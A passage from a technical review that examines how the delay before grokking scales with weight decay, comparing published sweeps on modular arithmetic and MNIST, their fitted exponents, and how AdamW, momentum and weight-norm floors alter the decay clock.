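Nanda and colleagues provide a rough check with the same network. They report average grokking times of about 3,000 steps at λ = 0.3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at λ = 1, and 20,000 at λ = 3. They presumably listed these numbers in reverse order, because they also write that weaker decay slows grokking, and the caption of their plot matches that claim. With the order corrected, grokking takes 20,000 steps at λ = 0.3 and about 3,000 at λ = 3.

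If grokking takes 20,000 steps at λ = 0.3, the inverse relation predicts 6,000 at λ = 1, which is within the reported range, and 2,000 at λ = 3, which is too few. Between λ = 0.3 and λ = 3, the exponent is 0.82. Subtracting 1,400 steps of memorisation from both grokking times raises it to 1.07. These are round numbers from only three settings, so they can't determine the exponent, but they are compatible with a delay inversely proportional to λ.

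### Why MNIST had to be altered

MNIST has 60,000 training images of digits. An ordinary network trained on all of them from standard starting weights improves on the training and test images at about the same time, so there is no delay to measure.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to how little the network has to learn about representing its inputs. In modular addition, test accuracy ranges from chance level with a bad representation of the numbers to 100% with a good one. They estimate that the range on MNIST is only 95% to 100%, because the raw pixels are already a nearly good enough representation.

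They checked this by blending each image with an ideal input that directly encodes its label. For a picture of a 2, the ideal input is a grid in which every pixel has the value 2. They measured the training and test losses at many blends and weight norms, using all 60,000 images. Both losses depended little on the blend, and they changed similarly as the norm changed. Large weights therefore did not create the gap between training and test performance required for grokking.

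Such a gap appears with less data. On a small training set, a network with oversized weights still fits its training images but does badly on new ones. A larger training set widens the range of norms at which the network generalises, so the gap shrinks or disappears. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only 1,000 of the images and raised α above 1. The network then fitted its training images quickly but improved on the test images much later.

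Both changes seem to matter. In the online discussion *Paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, one of the paper's authors wrote that the gap at different values of α often appears only when the training set is reduced. The author added that they did not yet understand why.

The loss function also matters. The main experiments use mean squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, whereas classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. A reviewer suspected that this choice explained grokking on MNIST, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with cross-entropy. They still got a delay, but the run they show used α = 100 and only 200 training images. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early on, stayed there for a long time, and then climbed to about 75%. Random guessing would give 10%, so this network had learned something general well before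 the late rise. They attribute the milder effect to networks generalising over a wider range of weight norms when trained with cross-entropy.

Liu and colleagues deliberately made the initial weights too large, so the MNIST sweep tests whether the time needed to shrink them is inversely proportional to the weight decay λ. It provides little evidence about classifiers with standard initial weights and plenty of data, where generalization usually isn't delayed.

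### The MNIST sweep

For the sweep, Liu and colleagues set α to 9 and again used four seeds. They trained the network with AdamW on batches of 200 images, so one pass through the 1,000 training images took five steps. They recorded the step at which test accuracy reached 70%. The 100% threshold used for modular addition would not work here, because a network trained on so few digits will always misread some new ones.

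Their plot covers weight decay (λ) from 0.001 to 10, four orders of magnitude, but the inverse relation held only between roughly 0.1 and 1. At very low decay the network generalised sooner than the relation predicts, "perhaps due to implicit regularization", meaning a tendency of training itself to favour solutions that generalise. Very high decay disturbed the optimisation.

If w_c is about the norm of the standard starting weights, w₀/w_c is 9, and the formula predicts a wait of about 2,200 steps at λ = 1, 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and 2.2 million at λ = 0.001. The paper doesn't state how far the measured times fell below these predictions. Too small a step budget is unlikely to explain the early generalisation, because the plot shows each seed separately and a limit on steps can't make an individual run generalise earlier.

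Agreement over one order of magnitude is fairly weak evidence for an exponent of exactly 1. Four seeds and no fitted slope make it hard to rule out an exponent such as 0.8. Liu and colleagues also identified the range from 0.1 to 1 after seeing the results, rather than predicting it from the argument about the norm.

On MNIST, the sweep supports the inverse-proportional relation only for weight decay (λ) between about 0.1 and 1. The paper's plot of MNIST generalisation time against the number of training images uses λ = 0.005, a twentieth of the lowest value in that range. A summary from the research institute of Liu and colleagues still states the result without limits: "Halving the weight decay doubles the grokking delay."

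### Missing numbers

For modular addition and MNIST, Liu and colleagues show plots of individual runs and training curves. They don't tabulate the grokking times or list the λ values, and they don't mention a step budget in describing these two sweeps. For the copying task, they don't say how many seeds they used. They report no fitted exponent, error range or measure of fit for any of the three sweeps.

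All the times are measured from the start of training, so they are T_grok and not the delay. This is easy to correct for in the copying task, since the time to fit the training data was the same at every λ. For the other two sweeps, the paper shows the training curves but doesn't give values for T_mem.

Later papers, such as the delay-law paper by Truong and colleagues, do report some of these numbers. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits one power law in λ, learning rate, amount of data and other settings to 297 runs that grokked. Its exponent for weight decay is 0.64, so a tenfold cut in λ makes the wait only about 4.4 times as long.

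## What exponent do later sweeps on algorithmic tasks give?

Most later sweeps give an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.2. Some of the values below 1 come from counting steps from the start of training, and rise to about 1 when memorisation time is subtracted. In two set-ups, raising weight decay (λ) above 0.5 shortened the delay before grokking far less than the inverse relation predicts.

Few papers publish an exponent for λ, so the exponents below are calculated from published step counts, usually those at the two ends of the λ range, unless the text cites a paper's own fit.

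### Norms or memorisation time?

The delay-law sweep by Truong and colleagues gives an exponent of 0.78 for T_grok and about 1.09 for the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs mod 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001, batches of 512 and ten seeds per setting. Every run between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 grokked.

The delays come from a norm-adjusted time in the paper's results:

(T_grok − T_mem)·λ / ln(V_mem/V_post)

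V_mem and V_post are the squared weight norms at memorisation and after grokking. The paper lists both, so the calculation can be reversed at each λ:

| λ | T_grok | Delay | T_mem | λ × delay | Norm-adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 600 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,190 | 710 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 447 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,110 | 990 | 434 |

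Truong and colleagues write that the changing norms fully explain why T_grok grows only sixfold when λ falls tenfold. But the norms lower the exponent only to about 0.93, which would still make T_grok grow 8.5-fold.

Memorisation time explains the rest. The delay, which excludes it, grows about 12-fold, leaving no shortfall. The norm correction makes the delays fit worse. If the delay were exactly inversely proportional to λ, then λ × delay would be constant. It varies by a factor of 1.27 across the four settings, while the norm-adjusted time varies by a factor of 1.44. Truong and colleagues present the adjusted time as an improvement on plain 1/λ scaling, but the whole improvement comes from also replacing T_grok with the delay.

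Memorisation time also rises with λ, from about 600 steps to 1,100, presumably because strong decay makes the training data harder to fit. This flattens the line for T_grok further. If memorisation had taken 600 steps at every λ, the exponent of T_grok would have been about 0.90.

Based on the scatter between seeds, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.03 for T_grok and 0.05 for the delay. An exponent of 1 or slightly above is compatible with the delay but not with T_grok. However, the recovered delays are approximate because they combine averages over seeds. In the ten runs the paper lists individually, all the times are also multiples of 200 steps, and 200 steps is a fifth of the delay at λ = 1.

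### The same task with faster memorisation

Truong and the same three colleagues ran another sweep on addition mod 97 for their first-passage paper. They again used a one-layer transformer, AdamW and η = 0.001, but trained on 40% of the pairs instead of half and used the whole training set for every update. Three runs grokked at each setting except the lowest, where two did.

| λ | Median T_grok | λ × T_grok |
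|---|---|---|
| 0.097 | 45,550 | 4,400 |
| 0.194 | 23,900 | 4,600 |
| 0.3 | 16,300 | 4,900 |
| 0.387 | 10,500 | 4,100 |
| 0.5 | 7,700 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

The end-to-end exponent is 1.15. In a separate experiment at λ = 1, memorisation took about 200 of the 3,000 steps, so it distorts T_grok much less than in the delay-law sweep. Subtracting 200 steps from every time raises the exponent to about 1.20.

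The paper's own fit gives an exponent of 1.26 ± 0.21, which doesn't exclude 1. The table suggests the excess over 1 comes mainly from strong weight decay. Between λ = 0.097 and λ = 0.5 the exponent is 1.08, and between 0.5 and 2 it is 1.23. Only one setting lies above 0.5, though, and in the delay-law sweep most runs at λ = 2 failed to grok.

Changing norms can't account for much of the excess either. By the time test accuracy passed 50%, V had fallen to between 16% and 25% of its value at memorisation across 15 settings of λ, the learning rate, p and the operation, so the logarithm of the fall ranged from 1.4 to 1.9. Even if those two extremes occurred at opposite ends of the λ range, they would change the exponent by only about 0.09.

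### Several tasks at once

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* has the most regular results at weak decay and a clear break at strong decay. The network is a two-layer transformer with about 300,000 weights and a separate output layer for each task. It learns addition and multiplication mod 97 together from half of the pairs, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and batches of 512. A second set of runs adds a third task, x² + y² mod 97. Both sets have three seeds per setting, and T_grok is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 90%.

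These are the average times for addition:

| λ | T_grok, two tasks | λ × T_grok | T_grok, three tasks | λ × T_grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,333 | 13,333 | 21,133 | 21,133 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 | 26,267 | 13,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 | 54,467 | 16,340 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 | 82,167 | 16,433 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 | 179,867 | 17,987 |

With two tasks, the exponent over the whole range is 0.87, but this doesn't match any part of the curve. The exponents for neighbouring settings are 1.12, 1.14 and 1.10 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, then drop to 0.29 between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the weight decay over that last interval shortened the wait by only 18%.

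The paper divides the runs into a fast regime at λ ≥ 0.5 and a slow one at λ ≤ 0.3, and suggests a critical value near 0.3. But the slope changes somewhere between 0.5 and 1, not near 0.3.

A fixed memorisation time does not explain this break, although memorisation time produced the low exponent in the delay-law sweep. If grokking time were a constant plus a term proportional to 1/λ, fitting the two strongest weight decay settings would require a constant of about 10,400 steps. The same formula would then predict 39,700 steps at λ = 0.1, less than half the measured time. The delay itself must therefore depend less on λ when weight decay is strong.

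The three-task runs show a similar break, with an exponent of 1.20 from λ = 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.31 from 0.5 to 1. They also vary a lot between seeds. At λ = 1, the three runs needed 13,900, 19,000 and 30,500 steps to grok addition. The slowest took longer than the run with the same seed at λ = 0.5, which needed 27,000. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the exponents for the individual seeds are 0.73, 1.03 and 1.08, so a sweep with a single seed at each λ could have given an exponent well below 1 or slightly above it.

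### A network trained without Adam

All the sweeps so far used AdamW, which the theorems on the inverse relation don't cover. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, ran one sweep much closer to the theory. They trained a plain feedforward network (an MLP) with four layers of 512 neurons on addition mod 97. They used gradient descent on the whole training set, with momentum, which adds a share of each step to the next one. The training set held only 20% of the pairs, which makes the wait long, and they reported the delay instead of T_grok.

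| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25.3 |

The exponent is 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.06 from the scatter between seeds. Of the later sweeps, this one agrees most cleanly with the inverse relation, because it needs no correction for memorisation time. At half the lowest λ in the table, the relation predicts a delay of 440,000 steps, more than the budget of 400,000. One of three runs at that λ grokked, after a delay of 388,000 steps.

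The exponent is slightly lower at strong weight decay. Manir and Rupa's five-seed averages for the two larger values of λ are 45,600 and 26,800 steps, which give an exponent of 0.77. The standard error is about 0.17, so the difference may be due to chance.

These values of λ are much smaller than the usual 0.1 to 1 for AdamW, partly because a given λ shrinks the weights faster here. The learning rate was 0.03 instead of 0.001, and momentum of 0.9 makes a steady pull on the weights about ten times as effective. At λ = 0.001, the weights shrink by roughly 0.03% per step when nothing opposes the decay, compared with 0.01% for AdamW at λ = 0.1.

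#### The noisy transformer sweep

Manir and Rupa also trained a one-layer transformer with AdamW on the same data, with three seeds at each λ. All 15 runs between λ = 0.1 and λ = 5 grokked, but the delays don't fall steadily:

| λ | Mean delay | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202,667 | 141,454 |
| 0.5 | 35,333 | 17,010 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 12,166 |
| 2 | 65,333 | 42,771 |
| 5 | 24,000 | 10,583 |

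The exponent is 0.55 between the smallest and largest weight decay, and a log-log fit to all five points gives 0.45. Between weight decays of 0.1 and 0.5 it is 1.09, but the standard error is about 0.3, so this estimate is consistent with a wide range of exponents.

Manir and Rupa took λ = 5 as the best setting and repeated it with five seeds. The average delay was 50,800 steps instead of 24,000. Their five-seed average at λ = 1, from another experiment, is also 50,800. The inverse relation predicts a fivefold difference between these settings, but the larger samples show none. As in the multi-task runs, the delay stops shrinking somewhere above λ = 0.5, although the results vary too much to say where.

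### An exponent for something other than λ

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* has a published exponent of 0.757, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.725 to 0.799. It looks like clear evidence against the inverse relation, but it isn't an exponent of λ. The fitted formula is

T_grok ∝ (λ − λ_c)^(−0.757)

where λ_c = 0.0158 is the estimated weight decay below which runs seldom grok. According to this formula, the time becomes infinite at λ_c. On a plot against λ, the slope therefore changes along the curve:

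a = 0.757·λ / (λ − 0.0158)

This is 0.90 at λ = 0.1 and 0.76 at λ = 2. The confidence interval also does not include the uncertainty in λ_c, for which the paper gives an interval of 0.011 to 0.020.

The step counts themselves are closer to the inverse relation. The experiment used a four-layer transformer trained with AdamW on half of the pairs for addition mod 97, with at least ten seeds per setting. As λ rose from 0.1 to 2, the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs (passes through the training data) to 83, which gives an exponent of 0.86.

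These are total times, so memorisation probably lowers the exponent here too. If memorisation took 30 epochs at both ends of the λ range, the delays would be 1,060 and 53 epochs, exactly a 20-fold difference for a 20-fold change in λ. The paper doesn't give the memorisation times needed to check this. But subtracting only 30 epochs would raise the exponent from 0.86 to 1, so 0.86 is weak evidence against an exponent of 1.

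### Is multiplication different from addition?

Multiplication mod a prime is almost the same task as addition. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 mod 97, and multiplying two powers of 5 adds their exponents mod 96. Without the zeros, the multiplication table mod 97 is therefore the addition table mod 96 with the numbers renamed. Networks in these experiments learn a separate vector for each number from random starting values, so the names make no difference and the two tasks should take about equally long to learn.

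Manir and Rupa left out the zeros, and their results agree with this. Over five seeds, the MLP had a mean delay of 24,800 steps on multiplication and 26,800 on addition. Their transformer had a mean delay of 35,200 steps on multiplication and 50,800 on addition, but the standard deviations were 17,470 and 38,745, so this difference could easily be chance.

When one network learned both tasks in the multi-task experiment, it grokked them almost together. Multiplication came first by an average of 67 to 200 steps at every λ from 0.2 to 1. At λ = 0.1, addition came first by 866 steps according to the paper's averages, but this conflicts with its text, where addition came first in only one run, by 100 steps. With three tasks and λ = 1, multiplication had a larger lead, from 1,600 to 12,600 steps.

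The delay-law paper is the exception. Truong and colleagues trained the same transformer on each task separately, at λ = 1:

| p | Delay, addition | Delay, multiplication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,086 | 4,280 | 2,194 |
| 67 | 1,715 | 4,040 | 2,325 |
| 89 | 1,328 | 3,440 | 2,112 |
| 97 | 950 | 3,320 | 2,370 |

They write that the larger fall in the norm directly predicts the longer wait on multiplication. At p = 97, ln(V_mem/V_post) is about 3.2 for multiplication and 2.6 for addition. By that measure, the wait on multiplication should be about 21% longer than on addition, but the measured delay is 3.5 times as long.

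The last column suggests another explanation. Multiplication adds 2,100 to 2,400 steps at every p, as if the network had one extra thing to learn. That could be the pairs containing a zero, which Truong and colleagues don't mention removing. These pairs make up 2% of the table at p = 97, so a network that got only these wrong would score 98%, just short of the 99% threshold that defines T_grok in this paper. The multi-task experiment's threshold is 90%, which a network can pass without learning the zeros. None of these papers tests this explanation.

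Subtraction may be slower than both. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* also compares four operations at seven weak decays between 0.003 and 0.07, with runs of up to 10,000 epochs. Between 70% and 73% of the runs grokked on addition, multiplication and division, compared with 49% on subtraction.

The exponent for multiplication alone remains open. The multi-task experiment gives 1.12 for both tasks between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, but the tasks share most of their weights, so the two values are not independent. Manir and Rupa tested multiplication at only one λ per network, and so did the delay-law paper.

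### How wide and how independent are the sweeps?

Including the three settings from Nanda and colleagues, there are eight later or supplementary sweeps with usable times. They come from five groups, three of which contributed two sweeps each. Five of the eight sweeps cover exactly a tenfold range of λ. The first-passage sweep and the four-layer transformer sweep each cover about a 20-fold range, and the transformer sweep by Manir and Rupa covers a 50-fold range. All eight are narrower than the original sweep by Liu and colleagues, which covers a 100-fold range.

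Over a tenfold range of weight decay, exponents of 0.9 and 1 predict grokking times that differ by only 26%. In the first-passage paper, T_grok varied by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so with three seeds at each end of the range, the standard error on the exponent is about 0.07. Over a thousandfold range, the two exponents would predict grokking times that differ by a factor of two.

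Wider grids have been run, but for other purposes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) covers λ from 0.01 to 3, plus zero, with six primes and five seeds. It tests whether the point at which memorisation and generalisation take equally long predicts the network size at which grokking begins. Its average times leave out runs that did not finish within the budget, so an exponent fitted to those averages would probably be too low.

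*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) has by far the finest grid, with 90 values of λ from 0.000005 to 0.002 at each of 84 learning rates. The task is addition mod 23, and the optimiser is gradient descent without momentum. The paper sorts the 7,560 runs by whether they grokked, only memorised, forgot the training data after learning it or never fitted it. One example run that grokked, at λ ≈ 0.00012 and η ≈ 2.4, reached 90% test accuracy at step 8,300. Times for all the runs that grokked would allow a much more precise estimate of the exponent, without the complications of Adam.

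Even a well-measured exponent wouldn't be enough to predict how long grokking takes in a new set-up. At λ ≈ 0.1 and η = 0.001, transformers trained with AdamW on addition mod 97 took 12,700 steps in the delay-law sweep, 45,550 in the first-passage sweep, 97,967 when they also learned multiplication, and over 200,000 when trained on only 20% of the pairs. The constant C therefore varies more than 15-fold between set-ups with the same p, λ and learning rate.

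In the table, "T" is T_grok unless marked as a delay, and the times run from the weakest decay to the strongest.

| Sweep | Network and optimiser | λ | Seeds per λ | T in steps | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, addition mod 113 | One-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.3 to 3 | Not stated | 20,000 to 3,000 | 0.82 (delay: 1.07) |
| Truong and colleagues, delay law, addition mod 97 | One-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 1 | 10 | 12,700 to 2,100 | 0.78 (delay: 1.09) |
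| Truong and colleagues, first passage, addition mod 97 | One-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.097 to 2 | 2 or 3 | 45,550 to 1,400 | 1.15 (own fit: 1.26 ± 0.21) |
| *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, addition with one other task | Two-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 97,967 to 13,333 | 0.87 (up to λ = 0.5: 1.12) |
| *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, addition with two other tasks | Two-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 179,867 to 21,133 | 0.93 (up to λ = 0.5: 1.20) |
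| Manir and Rupa, addition mod 97 | Four-layer MLP, gradient descent with momentum | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3 | Delay: 220,000 to 25,333 | 0.94 |
| Manir and Rupa, addition mod 97 | One-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 5 | 3 | Delay: 202,667 to 24,000 | 0.55 |
| *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, addition mod 97 | Four-layer transformer, AdamW | 0.1 to 2 | 10 or more | 1,090 to 83 epochs | 0.86 |

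## How do AdamW and the learning rate change the speed of the decay?

Weight decay alone shrinks the weights to 37% of their size in 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the natural unit of time for the inverse relation. AdamW's gradient steps stay large even when the gradient is tiny, so they keep opposing the decay after memorisation. The norm therefore falls more slowly than it would under decay alone, and it levels off well above zero.

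### AdamW as a moving average

The same unit of time appears in a result by Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*. They show that the weights AdamW produces are a moving average of its recent updates. Write uₜ for the update m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε) before the learning rate scales it. AdamW's rule then becomes

θₜ = (1 − 1/τ)·θₜ₋₁ + (1/τ)·(−uₜ/λ), with τ = 1/(ηλ)

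Each weight is thus an average of −u/λ over roughly the last τ steps. An update from τ steps ago counts 37% as much as the latest one, and an update from 3τ steps ago counts 5% as much. The starting weights decay at the same rate. After memorisation, the updates that memorised the data gradually lose their influence, and the weights retain only what newer updates keep renewing.

Knowing the decay time τ is not enough to predict the grokking delay, because the delay is a different multiple of τ in different experiments. At η = 0.001, the delay was about 1τ in the delay-law sweep at λ = 1, nearly 3τ in the first-passage experiments at λ = 1, and 20τ for Manir and Rupa's transformer at λ = 0.1.

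Wang and Aitchison also measure τ in epochs, by dividing it by the number of steps in one pass through the data. They were studying how to set weight decay for larger models and datasets, and found that the best τ in epochs changes little as the dataset grows. For grokking, the choice between steps and epochs matters mainly when comparing papers. For example, 1,000 steps are about 109 epochs in the delay-law sweep, which uses 4,704 training pairs and batches of 512, but 1,000 epochs with full-batch training.

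Their main theorem concerns networks whose outputs stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by a positive constant. If two AdamW runs of such a network have the same product ηλ and the same size of η relative to the starting weights, they go through the same sequence of outputs, even if their learning rates and weight decays differ. (The theorem also rescales the tiny constant ε.)

So changing η is not equivalent to changing λ. Halving either one doubles τ, but halving η also makes each step half as large relative to the starting weights. By the theorem, halving η has the same effect as halving λ and doubling the initialisation scale α. Since larger starting weights tend to delay grokking, grokking time could depend more steeply on η than on λ. This is only a guide, because the transformers in grokking experiments are only partly insensitive to the scale of their weights.

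### Why the norm levels off

Adam's steps, unlike those of plain gradient descent, don't shrink with the gradient. If all the gradients become 1,000 times smaller, m̂ and √v̂ shrink by the same factor, so the step stays the same. A gradient that keeps its sign therefore moves the weight by about η per step, unless it is so small that ε matters.

The assumption that only decay acts after memorisation fails for AdamW, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. In their first-passage experiments, they measured a squared norm V of about 11,800 at memorisation. The network has about 220,000 weights, so a typical weight was about 0.23. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay moves such a weight by 0.00023 per step, while AdamW's gradient-based step can be as large as 0.001.

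Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi analyse the resulting balance in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2024), and Truong and colleagues apply their result to grokking. Suppose that AdamW's steps after memorisation have no consistent direction. On average they then add η² per weight to V at each step, while decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ. (The 2 is there because V is the square of the norm.) The two cancel when

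V∞ = ηN / (2λ)

where N is the number of weights. V approaches this value instead of zero:

V(t) = V∞ + (V_mem − V∞)·e^(−2ηλt)

where t counts the steps since memorisation.

The weight-decay sweep in the delay-law paper gives a rough test of whether V after grokking is inversely proportional to λ. If it is, λ times V should be constant. The measured product was 266 at λ = 1, 284 at 0.5, 291 at 0.3 and 194 at 0.1, which is fairly constant given that V itself rose more than sevenfold. However, the formula gives V∞ = 110 for this network at λ = 1, less than half the measured value. One likely reason is that the formula treats the updates as pure noise, whereas some weights must stay large for the network to keep fitting its data.

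With a floor, the number of steps until V reaches a threshold V* is

ln[(V_mem − V∞)/(V* − V∞)] / (2ηλ)

The time scale is still 1/(ηλ), but the logarithm grows when the threshold V* is close to the floor. For example, with V_mem = 12,000 and V* = 2,500, the logarithm is 1.57 without a floor, 1.75 with a floor of 500 and 3.0 with a floor of 2,000. A high floor can nearly double the wait without any change in η or λ.

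### Momentum and coupled decay

Gradient descent with momentum, or heavy-ball, adds a fraction β of each step to the next. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solves it exactly for linear models with squared loss and full-batch training.

Take a direction in which the training loss is flat, so that only weight decay acts, and let q be the weights' position along it. If the decay is coupled, it passes through the momentum. Each pull of −ηλq is repeated in the following steps with strength β, β² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − β) times the original pull. If the decay is decoupled, each pull acts once. The clocks are therefore

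- (1 − β)/(ηλ) for coupled decay
- 1/(ηλ) for decoupled decay

With the usual β = 0.9, coupled decay is ten times as fast.

The coupled formula is an approximation for weak decay. Exactly, q obeys

qₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)·qₖ − β·qₖ₋₁

and after a brief transient it shrinks by a constant factor ρ₀ per step, where

ρ₀ = [a + √(a² − 4β)] / 2, with a = 1 + β − ηλ

This holds when ηλ is below (1 − √β)², or about 0.0026 for β = 0.9. At η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, Kim measured shrinkage of 0.208% per step with coupled decay and 0.010% with decoupled decay. The ratio is 20.8, close to the 20 that the simple formula gives.

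#### Which weights matter

Those measurements come from a linear model with 60 weights, 20 inputs and 8 training examples. The examples fix the weights along 8 directions. Of the other 52 directions, 12 affect predictions on new inputs and 40 don't affect any predictions. Weight decay shrinks the weights along all 52 at the same rate, but only the 12 can delay generalisation. Much of the fall in the total norm may therefore be unrelated to test performance.

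After the model had fitted its data, Kim also multiplied the part of the weights in those 12 directions by various factors. This did not change the training predictions, but it shifted the wait by 480 steps times the natural logarithm of the factor, so a tenfold enlargement added about 1,100 steps. The formula of Liu and colleagues has the same logarithmic dependence on starting size, but it uses the norm of all the weights instead of only the relevant part.

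#### The 27-setting test

Kim then tested the coupled clock on a real case of grokking, addition mod 17. A two-layer network with 128 hidden neurons trained on 158 of the 289 pairs, starting from weights five times the standard size. Kim tried every combination of three learning rates (0.2, 0.5 and 1), three weight decays (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003) and three values of β (0.8, 0.9 and 0.95). On a log-log plot of the time to 90% test accuracy against (1 − β)/(ηλ), the slope was 1.01.

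This result supports the combined formula over a 60-fold range of the clock, but it is weaker evidence about λ alone, which varied only threefold. If the exponent for λ were 0.8 and the dependence on η and β were exactly as predicted, the slope over the full grid would still be about 0.96. All 27 settings shared one random seed, and the fit excluded runs that did not reach 90% within the step budget.

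In one run with η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, the clock was about 1,670 steps. The network fitted its training data after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500, or 6.3 clock units. Late in training, the test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per step, 25% below the predicted 0.0006. But the weights in the directions that Kim identified as relevant at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly than that. Kim attributes this to the network still learning new features, which changes the set of relevant directions.

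The momentum factor also helps to compare Manir and Rupa's MLP sweep with other experiments. If the decay was coupled, one clock unit was 33,300 steps at λ = 0.0001 and 3,330 at λ = 0.001. The delays would then be 6.6 and 7.6 units, similar to what Kim's network showed on a much smaller task.

Nobody has yet compared the speeds of coupled and decoupled weight decay in a network that groks. Kim's neural network used only coupled decay, and the comparison with decoupled decay comes from the linear model. The theory also excludes adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

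#### Coupled decay in Adam

Under Adam, a single number for the speed of coupled decay would be misleading, because Adam rescales the decay differently for each weight. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes an experiment in which a layer shrank unevenly as a result. When a network trained this way had just fitted its training data, the outgoing weights of its 256 first-layer neurons were almost equal in size. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the weights were as concentrated as if only 151 to 172 neurons carried them equally and the rest had none. Neurons that received small gradients ended up with small outgoing weights.

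### The first-passage law

Since no theory gives the speed at which the norm falls under AdamW, Truong and colleagues measured it. Their first-passage law treats grokking as the moment when V first falls to a threshold V*:

T_grok − T_mem ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

The correction factor κ is the measured rate at which ln V falls, divided by the rate 2ηλ that weight decay alone would produce. In 39 runs of a one-layer transformer, the median κ was 0.24, so ln V typically fell at about a quarter of that rate.

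If ln V falls at a constant rate, the time it takes equals the total fall divided by the rate, so part of the law is true by arithmetic. The law is informative only if κ and V* can be measured in one setting and used in others.

Truong and colleagues calibrated both at η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97. They took the median κ, 0.252, and the median V at which test accuracy first reached 50%, which was 2,501. With V_mem = 11,800, the law then gives

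ln(11,800/2,501) / (2 × 0.252 × 0.001) ≈ 3,100 steps

and the measured delay at this setting was about 2,800.

#### How accurate is it?

The main test used 26 runs at nine other combinations of η and λ, with delays spanning a 41-fold range. The average error was 17.7%. Runs that differ only in their seed vary by about 20%, so little improvement was possible. The average error for each combination ranged from 10% at η = 0.0001 to 31% at λ = 0.5.

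Most of this accuracy comes from the 1/(ηλ) scaling. Grokking took about 3,000 steps at the calibration setting. Multiplying 3,000 by the factor by which 1/(ηλ) changes, without using the norm, gives predictions that miss the nine median grokking times by 23% on average. This figure is not quite comparable with the 17.7%, which is an average over individual runs, and those are noisier than medians. But the norms evidently improve the predictions only modestly.

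In the one-layer transformer, V* is a fairly stable fraction of V_mem, about a fifth, so the logarithm in the law is always about 1.6. With κ = 0.24, the delay is roughly 3.4/(ηλ), so the law is almost the same as the plain inverse relation for this network.

κ is less stable than the name "constant" suggests. It stayed between 0.19 and 0.27 for λ from 0.1 to 1, but rose to 0.51 at λ = 2. Such a rise halves the predicted delay, on top of the usual effect of a larger λ, and it could explain why the first-passage sweep gave an exponent above 1 at strong decay. The median κ was also 0.21 for an MLP, 0.37 for a two-layer transformer and 0.175 for another two-layer transformer with different normalisation. Anyone who wants to use the law for a new architecture has to measure κ first.

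Truong and colleagues report an average error of 18.0% when they add MLP runs to the test. Four of the ten calibration runs were also MLP runs, which weakens the result as evidence of transfer between architectures.

The law's predictions are least accurate when p changes. With the same κ and V*, the average error was 46% at p = 67 and 70% at p = 53. Truong and colleagues link these errors to the threshold V*, which was only 1,203 at p = 53. But the lower threshold explains a small part of the error. With V* = 1,203 and a V_mem of about 7,300, the law predicts 3,600 steps, while the median grokking time was 8,100.

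#### The earlier predictor

The delay-law paper, which appeared two months earlier, also has a predictor. At the time of memorisation, it estimates the delay from three inputs, with an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds (95% confidence interval: 30.0% to 39.4%). The two papers used different training set-ups, so the fall in error from 34.6% to 17.7% doesn't necessarily show progress.

The later paper allows a fairer comparison because it also tests a version of the law with the final norm V_post in place of V*. This version is essentially the delay-law formula with κ added. Its average error on the same 26 runs was 32.8%. The final norm is a poor target because the network generalises long before V reaches it. How far V still has to fall at that point depends on λ, so the predictions go from 11% too low at λ = 0.097 to 57% too high at λ = 2.

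The threshold version also cannot predict the delay until the network has memorised its training data, because it needs V_mem.

### Do the published rates agree?

The papers appear to disagree about whether AdamW speeds up or slows down the decay. According to the delay-law paper, AdamW shrinks V at 1.41ηλ per step, 41% faster than weight decay alone. According to the first-passage paper, AdamW shrinks V about a quarter as fast as weight decay alone.

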